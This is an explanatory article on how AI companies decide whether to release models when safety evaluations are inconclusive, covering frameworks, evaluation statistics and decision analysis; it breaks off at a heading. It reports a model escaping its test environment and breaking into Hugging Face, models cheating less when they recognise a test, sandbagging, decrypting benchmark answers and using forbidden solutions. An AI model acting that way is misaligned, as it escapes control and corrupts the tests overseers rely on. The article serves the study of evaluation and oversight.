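# How AI Companies Decide Whether to Release a Model When Safety Tests Are Inconclusive

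## How an AI model reaches release and where safety tests come in

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing a new model, the company tests whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computers. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or tends to do, and they inform the company's safety decisions. Some evaluations are inconclusive, and the company still has to decide whether to release the model, mostly under rules it wrote itself. Those rules form its safety framework, a published policy on which abilities count as dangerous, what protections they require, and who decides.

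### From training to general release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes a convenient example, because the company published notes at several points along the way.

The company first trains the model on a great deal of text, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process strengthens whatever worked. At this stage, the company must decide whether training may continue and how to contain the model. This decision became more pressing for OpenAI in July 2026, when another of its models, which it never planned to release, got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the break-in and OpenAI's response. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training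 for two weeks, although Astra had no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed a large reinforcement learning run for future versions until 28 August while it raised the security standard for the training environment.

Companies test a model during development and again before each later step. Astra's early results were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of cyber ability in its framework, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Ruling out a level means showing with enough confidence that the model is below it, so failing to rule it out does not show that the model has reached it. The company must then decide how to treat the model while testing continues. OpenAI chose to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

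OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the tests that followed, in which experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, without giving it any hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the shipped product's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level that the company had earlier been unable to rule out.

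Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without a public release. The company decides whether to let the model out of the research environment, and who gets access. This is a significant step because, according to 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" evaluations of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), which the model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

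Staff use also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a different model exposed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. Good results before internal deployment are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem, at least for models that work unattended for hours or days.

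Next, the company decides whether to give anyone outside access to the model, and on what terms. A limited release restricts who can use the model or what they can use it for. Astra's release on 3 September had both kinds of limit. OpenAI gave it first to a small set of organisations and said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. The version for general release also had some abilities blocked. It would review code for security flaws and patch them, but it would refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI reserved the more advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with access for other defenders to follow. A model can therefore be in general release for some uses and limited release for others.

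After general release, the company watches for misuse, investigates suspicious accounts, and can still tighten the protections or withdraw the model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and the protections around it.

### The two questions

Those reviews assess whether the model is capable of serious harm and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies both criteria fairly precisely. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI handles many lesser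 harms outside the framework.

For each kind of ability, the company sets capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which it says it needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if it can give meaningful help to a person with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the upper threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help.

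The thresholds are written in words, but most evaluations produce numbers, so somebody has to decide what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. One of Astra's biology evaluations shows how uncertain that decision can be. The model had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve, and OpenAI measured its error, so lower scores were better. The company treated an error of 9.40 as a sign that a model might have an upper-threshold ability. It based that figure on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the approach preliminary. Astra scored 13.13, and a variant that OpenAI calls "helpful-only" scored 12.58. Testers use such variants to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Both errors were well above 9.40, which is reassuring only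 to the extent that 9.40 was a good cutoff.

The second question is about safeguards, which reduce the harm a capable model could do. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring, limits on access, and training the model to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. The risk that remains with all safeguards in place is called residual risk, and a company must decide whether to accept it before releasing the model. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This leaves room for judgement, and the company's leadership decides on the advice of an internal safety group.

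The safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do. Under the framework, a model below the lower threshold for some kind of harm does not need the special safeguards for that harm. If the company is unsure what its model can do, it is also unsure how good the safeguards have to be, or whether the model needs them at all.

Outsiders see the answers mainly in the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and the reasons for release. Companies can revise a system card after publishing it. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

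### Names of the levels

Each company has its own vocabulary for thresholds, and the terms do not line up.

- OpenAI has two levels. High marks abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before release. Critical marks abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical.
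- Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) are sets of protections, with higher numbers for stricter ones. The company names its capability thresholds separately. CBRN-3, for example, was its term for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections. "Critical" here covers all of the company's thresholds, whereas at OpenAI it is the upper of two.

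### How the frameworks came about

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and four more have since joined them. In its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

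Lawmakers then built on what the companies had written. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but it largely leaves each company to decide where to set them. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. In response, OpenAI (2026) wrote a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, around the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

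Meanwhile, the companies have been revising their original policies, sometimes weakening them. Anthropic's early policy implied that the company would pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment and the series of increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs), though the company kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's main argument was that if one company pauses alone, it falls behind and less careful rivals take the lead.

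In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, make a second argument that bears more directly on unclear tests. They explain that crossing a threshold under the old policy would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed. When the evidence is mixed, that incentive can determine the decision even if nobody falsifies a result. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change in policy but now partly support it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic must now publish, which give its overall assessment of risk and its reasons for going ahead.

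OpenAI reached a similar point in August 2026, for a different reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite its framework, which dated mostly from 2023, because it judged that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards, a rule that was easier to write when no model was near that level.

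### An invented case

Suppose a company has finished a model, K, and its one rule is to stop if the model is dangerous, meaning able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company runs three evaluations.

The first test is a written quiz on laboratory knowledge, and K beats most of the experts who took it. The company does not treat this as proof, because knowing the answers to a quiz is not the same as being able to make an experiment work. In the second, K has to find the mistakes in laboratory plans. It scores 52%, below the 60% that the company decided beforehand would be worrying. A week earlier it scored 45%, and the score rose after an engineer rewrote the instructions, so nobody knows what it would be after another week of rewriting.

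For the third evaluation, the company recruits 24 volunteers without laboratory experience and asks them to carry out a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half may use K and half have only a search engine. Five of the twelve with K succeed, compared with three of the twelve without it. If K didn't help at all, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in K's favour about one time in three. But the results are also consistent with K raising a novice's chance of success by about 50 percentage points, and the study is too small to distinguish between these two possibilities.

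The safeguards look decent. Hired attackers got past the filters in two of 200 attempts. The company has closed both gaps but does not know how many others exist.

The company's rule could mean either "stop when the tests show danger" or "stop unless the tests show safety". The tests on model K have shown neither danger nor safety, so the company may release K under the first reading but not under the second. More data would help only if the company could say in advance how sure it needs to be. The rule also allows only "stop" or "go", so it doesn't cover options in between, such as releasing K with its biology answers switched off for everyone except a few vetted laboratories.

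## Finding out why a test result is inconclusive

Model K's three results were inconclusive for different reasons, so each needs different work. More volunteers would help with the trial. But more laboratory plans would not show where the rising score on the second test would stop, and more questions of the same kind would not make the quiz hard enough to distinguish a knowledgeable model from a dangerous one.

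Some results are inconclusive because companies design most evaluations to give a clear answer in only one direction. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A rule-out evaluation is easier than the harmful task itself, so a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in evaluation aims to show that a model has crossed a threshold. It is harder and more expensive, and usually involves human participants. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some of its evaluations can help to rule out a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. Unclear results therefore become more common once models start to do well on the easier tests.

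### Scores close to the trigger

Suppose a company will act if its model can do at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. It writes 40 such tasks and the model passes 17, or 42.5%. Another 40 tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and the company needs to know how different. A common tool for this is the Wilson interval, the range of true success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

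(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 17 of 40, the interval is 28.5% to 57.8%, so the true rate could be on either side of the 50% trigger. If the model had passed 170 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 42.5%, but the interval would narrow to between 37.7% and 47.4%, entirely below the trigger. At that score, the company needs about 171 tasks before the top of the interval drops below 50%.

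All of this assumes the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 400 tasks are 40 scenarios with ten variants each. If a model that solves one variant usually solves the other nine, the extra variants add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 400 tasks provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 32% and 54%. Even a correlation of 0.15 brings the top of the interval back to 50%. The company can detect the problem by checking whether passes and failures cluster by scenario, and fix it by writing new scenarios.

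Running the same tasks again doesn't help much either. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026) reported that the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming tasks over repeated runs. Anthropic recorded this as below the trigger of 22.5 (50%), without giving an interval. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, 45 tasks give a range of roughly 33% to 61% for the model's success rate. Repeated runs remove some of the luck within each task, but they can't show how the model would do on 45 other tasks. Little depended on this result, since Anthropic had already put in place the protections for models above the trigger.

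A company can also leave a safety margin between the result that triggers action and the level it considers dangerous. If it believes danger begins at 50%, it might act at 45%. Then 170 of 400 is no longer good enough, because the interval reaches 47.4%. The model would have to score 160 or lower, or the company would need about 1,500 independent tasks with the score still at 42.5%.

So a margin makes more results inconclusive. The case for having one anyway is that the interval only covers luck in the choice of tasks, whereas a margin also gives some protection against mistakes that a larger sample wouldn't fix, such as poor prompting, and against improvements in tools after the test. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" work this way. In a late 2025 comparison of companies' testing, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as having crossed the alert threshold for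 help with cyberattacks but not reached the capability level itself.

### Weak elicitation

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the result from the equivalent of about a day of expert work to more than a working week.

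The trigger in this test was 100-fold, so the model exceeded it either way. If the trigger had been 300-fold, testing with the standard scaffold would have wrongly shown the model to be below it.

OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what a model can do. An upper bound would be more useful for ruling out danger, because the company wants to know the most that a skilled and patient attacker could get from the model. Weak elicitation always errs towards making the model look safer.

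Signs of weak elicitation include refusals, scores that keep rising as testers put in more work, and failures with trivial causes, such as an answer in the wrong format. Helpful-only variants get around refusals but don't always perform best. On one virology task, the final version of Claude Opus 4 did better than the helpful-only variants, so both are worth testing. Testers can improve elicitation by refining the prompts and tools until further work no longer raises scores, training a copy of the model on similar tasks, and having a second team try.

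Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 if Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would have no way to tell which of the 30 was right. That seems reasonable for biology questions, but it would be a mistake in cybersecurity, where an attacker finds out at once whether an attack works. For cybersecurity, Anthropic counts success in any of 30 attempts.

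### Saturated tests and the staff survey

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates them or shows the limits of their abilities. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It also passed the thresholds on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. For one suite of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that it could be confident a model was not dangerous if it scored below 0.6. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604.

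Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were increasingly hard to measure.

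When a model saturates a test, the company can write harder ones, but these take time to write and check, and the next model may saturate them too. Alternatively, it can look for another kind of evidence, as Anthropic did when deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches this threshold if it could take over all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company.

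Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It included people in general research and infrastructure roles because heavy users might have work that was unusually easy to automate. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

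Some of those last five had given other answers that fit poorly with this one, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of sixteen. On that basis, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, though it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

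METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds serious faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result would not show that the risk was low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since the label above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. In addition, one of the five never directly gave a revised answer, so the accurate count is fifteen below 50% and one unknown.

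The follow-ups were also one-sided, because Anthropic checked for misunderstandings only among people whose answers implied more risk. The other eleven could have misread the question too. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also objected to the question, because AI could speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while humans still chose the direction.

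METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from public use, and METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The survey is fair evidence that most of these employees did not see Opus 4.6 as an obvious replacement for a junior colleague, but it is much weaker evidence of how close the model was to being one.

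### Proxies and a trial that was hard to read

Companies cannot directly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, so they measure something related, called a proxy. The result is inconclusive when a model does well on the proxy but nobody can say what that means for the real danger. For example, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on SecureBio's biology questions. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, but Anthropic did not know what score should count as a pass. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg) raises the same doubt about companies' biology testing in general.

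Trials with human participants test something closer to the real danger, but few companies run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. Anthropic reported the Opus 4 score as 2.53 times the control group's. A group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the control score.

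Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The arithmetic supports that caution, because groups of nine give a rough 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.8 to 3.6. That interval assumes the ±13 points describe the spread between individual participants, and it would be wider under other readings.

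The upper limit was also flawed. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, and quotes a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative limit, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105%. The trial could therefore reassure the company or leave it in doubt, but no score could have put the model over the upper limit.

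More participants would have narrowed the interval but not clarified what the scores meant. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so even a much better plan was unworkable. Anthropic calls written planning a substantially weaker proxy than a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. The experts it consulted disagreed about how much practical skill matters. Only studies in which people do harmless laboratory work can address that question, and Anthropic has funded some.

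In a later trial, the problem was that the groups being compared had different amounts of time. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The group using Claude Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6 failures. Earlier groups had averaged 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5 and 8.4 in two days with Opus 4. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the difference was due to the model.

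After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for this test. Originally, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important warning sign, and the new figure was 1.8. The result of 6.6 was on the safe side of both, but an average of 3 would have been a warning only under the old rule. A stricter standard for a usable protocol may well be right, but the change would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it before the model came up for testing, and if all the groups had had the same amount of time.

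### Disagreement between tests and experts

The other biology evaluations of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive because their results conflicted. On one virology task, it scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger. On a second task, it scored 72%, in a middle range that called for more evaluation. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far fewer than the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process and critical errors in others. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution.

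Averaging such results would be a mistake, because they cover different steps. The risk depends on whether an attacker could get around the steps where the model fails. If one of those steps is unavoidable, high scores elsewhere are less worrying. Some disagreements also come from bad measurement. Anthropic considered the grading of the 33 questions unreliable, and in a case like that a second set of graders would help.

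The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), provides a more recent example. In one biology exercise, 13 of the 16 participants thought their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, yet graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' view and the low scores can both be right, since a model may save people a lot of time on a plan that would not work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complains that the company never said what number would have changed its conclusion.

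Experts can also disagree after seeing the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data, but reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. More data of the same kind may not help at that point. The two sides would do better to agree in advance on an observation that would favour one interpretation over another.

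### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects Anthropic's figures on how often this is in doubt. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested shaped its choices. It found this in 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures do not show whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of that.

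A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, and told the model at the start that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a very obvious hint, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, a low rate of misbehaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of a low rate in real use.

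A model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. This check only catches sandbagging that leaves traces in the text. A model can also score higher by recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web research test and decrypted the answers.

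Companies can best resolve this kind of doubt by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test and comparing the results. They can also make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. If they suspect sandbagging, they can train a copy of the model on the tasks and see whether its score rises sharply.

### Retesting until a version passes

Companies test many versions of a model during training and use the results to improve it. Critics object that this makes the final result weaker evidence, because the released version was always going to be one that passed.

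If a company tests several versions of a model on the same situations, one may pass by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations and passes a test only if it behaves well in all 20 of the test's situations. It has about a 12% chance of passing. If the company tests ten versions, and the training in between changes which situations go wrong but not the overall rate, the chance that at least one version passes is about 73%, although none of them is any safer. On 20 new situations, the version that passed would again have only about a 12% chance. Training the model on the test situations themselves would be even worse, since the model could learn to behave well only in those situations.

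Critics raised this objection about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic researchers replied that it did not describe their process well. They said that they had not trained the model hard against those tests, and that many of the tests were open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour rather than a fixed list. When training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, they gave more weight to others. They also thought it helped to test many versions, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage. But they conceded that they had not held any test back entirely until the end, and that a company could also overfit to its own testers by retraining the model until the testers found nothing more.

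The reply is persuasive against the simplest form of the objection, and the concession suggests that a company could address the rest by holding back some tests and running them only once, on the version it intends to release. This is difficult because if the model fails, the company will want to use the result to fix it, and will then need another unused test.

### Bad tendencies without a threshold

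Sometimes the measurement is clear but the company still doesn't know what to do. Opus 4.6 consistently used explicitly forbidden solutions on two subtasks of the code-speedup evaluation. Anthropic had already seen this in Opus 4.5. There was little doubt about the behavior, but there was no threshold for how much rule-breaking would be too much.

This is common for tendencies, because companies' thresholds are mostly about abilities. OpenAI's governance framework has risk tiers for loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model), but it describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is also exploratory, and the company expects to manage much of that risk by monitoring models after release.

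Further testing can make the measured rate more precise, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable, which depends on how the model is used. A small team that checks everything may be able to tolerate a model that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, but at a million tasks a day, that rate means about 100 harmful acts daily. Without a set limit on the rate, companies make an overall judgement and express it in words. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

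## What to assume when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A company whose safety tests are inconclusive must choose whether to treat the model as harmless until someone shows that it is dangerous, or as dangerous until someone shows that it is harmless. Lawyers call this kind of choice the burden of proof. It matters little unless the evidence is weak, in which case it more or less decides the outcome.

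### Showing danger or showing safety

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can go wrong under the more relaxed assumption. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had safeguards on its public products at the time but did not apply them to this model because nobody thought it needed them. When the company later tested those safeguards, it concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

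OpenAI has since reversed the assumption and now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not anyone has found that model dangerous. Similarly, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Another argument for making companies show that a model is safe is that they run most of the tests and also profit from the release. A company that has to act only on proof of danger benefits from poor tests. Requiring it to show safety gives it a reason to improve them, because poor tests would then cost it money.

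The objection is that nobody can show that a model completely lacks an ability, since better prompting or tools might always bring out more. A strict rule that required such proof would block every release. A milder rule still hinders people with legitimate work to do. With its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which security staff use to check whether a flaw is real and urgent. With the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards let through 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

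When companies cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they have mostly settled on a compromise. They treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, add the matching safeguards, and release it. This precautionary classification is attractive as long as the safeguards cost much less than keeping the model off the market.

The written rules are less cautious than this practice. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model scores below preset levels on automated tests, the internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. The framework is stricter about safeguards, because the group must be confident that they sufficiently minimise the risk before it recommends release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct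 evidence". It gives this as an example of what OpenAI has done, without promising that the company will always do it.

### The break-even point and the value of a test

Suppose a company is going to release a model and only has to decide whether to add safeguards. The safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would cause harm worth 50 units without safeguards and 10 units with them, since they prevent 80% of the harm.

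If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are

without safeguards: 50p

with safeguards: 1 + 10p

If safeguards would prevent harm equal to 40 times their cost when a model is dangerous, and p is the chance that it is dangerous, then the expected benefit equals the cost when 40p = 1. The safeguards are therefore worth using once p exceeds 2.5%, so even a company that is 97% sure its model is harmless should use them. More generally, the break-even chance is the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent if the model were dangerous.

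At a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss is 5 if the company releases the model without safeguards and 2 if it adds them. Now suppose the company could buy a perfect test. Nine times out of ten, the test would show that the model is harmless, and the company would lose nothing. The tenth time, it would add safeguards, and its total loss would be 11. The average loss is 1.1, which is 0.9 less than with safeguards and no test, so the test is worth up to 0.9, counting both its price and the losses from any delay. Above that, the company should skip the test and add the safeguards.

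| Chance of danger | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Cost with a perfect test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.275 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 15.00 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.70 |

The test is most valuable at the break-even point, where the company is least sure whether to add safeguards. Above that point, the company would add safeguards anyway, so a test could only spare it the ones it didn't need. This is a good reason to classify a model as having a dangerous capability, as a precaution, instead of testing it for another three months.

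Real tests make mistakes, which lowers their value further. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.4%. The company can then release it without safeguards, and the test is worth 0.33. If the test catches only 80% of dangerous models, a clean result leaves the chance at 2.7%, still above the break-even point. The company should then add safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to this decision.

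The result also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only 20% of the harm, the break-even point would rise to 10%. Both options end in release, so the example can't be used to decide whether to release the model at all. Even with safeguards, releasing a model that is certainly dangerous would lead to a loss of 11, which the company would have to compare with the benefits of release.

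### When nobody has the numbers

No company can estimate these figures with much confidence for a biological weapon. There is no long record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate a rate from, and the safeguards have to stop attackers who may not have tried yet. Uncertainty about the harm alone is enough to make the calculation unreliable. If the harm could be anywhere from 5 to 500 units, the break-even point could be anywhere from 25% to 0.25%. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but the tiers in its governance framework describe abilities in words and do not set an acceptable probability.

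If safeguards are easy to add and the possible harm is enormous, a company should add them whether the chance of danger is 4% or 40%. It only needs to decide whether it can dismiss the possibility. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a usable rule in these cases, but not when the response is burdensome.

Companies can also act before they have to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections during ordinary development, before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, it added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for work on safeguards to start when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

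OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far it trusts each test. This is reasonable, since a fixed formula would give a badly designed test as much weight as a good one. But two careful groups with the same results could classify a model differently.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

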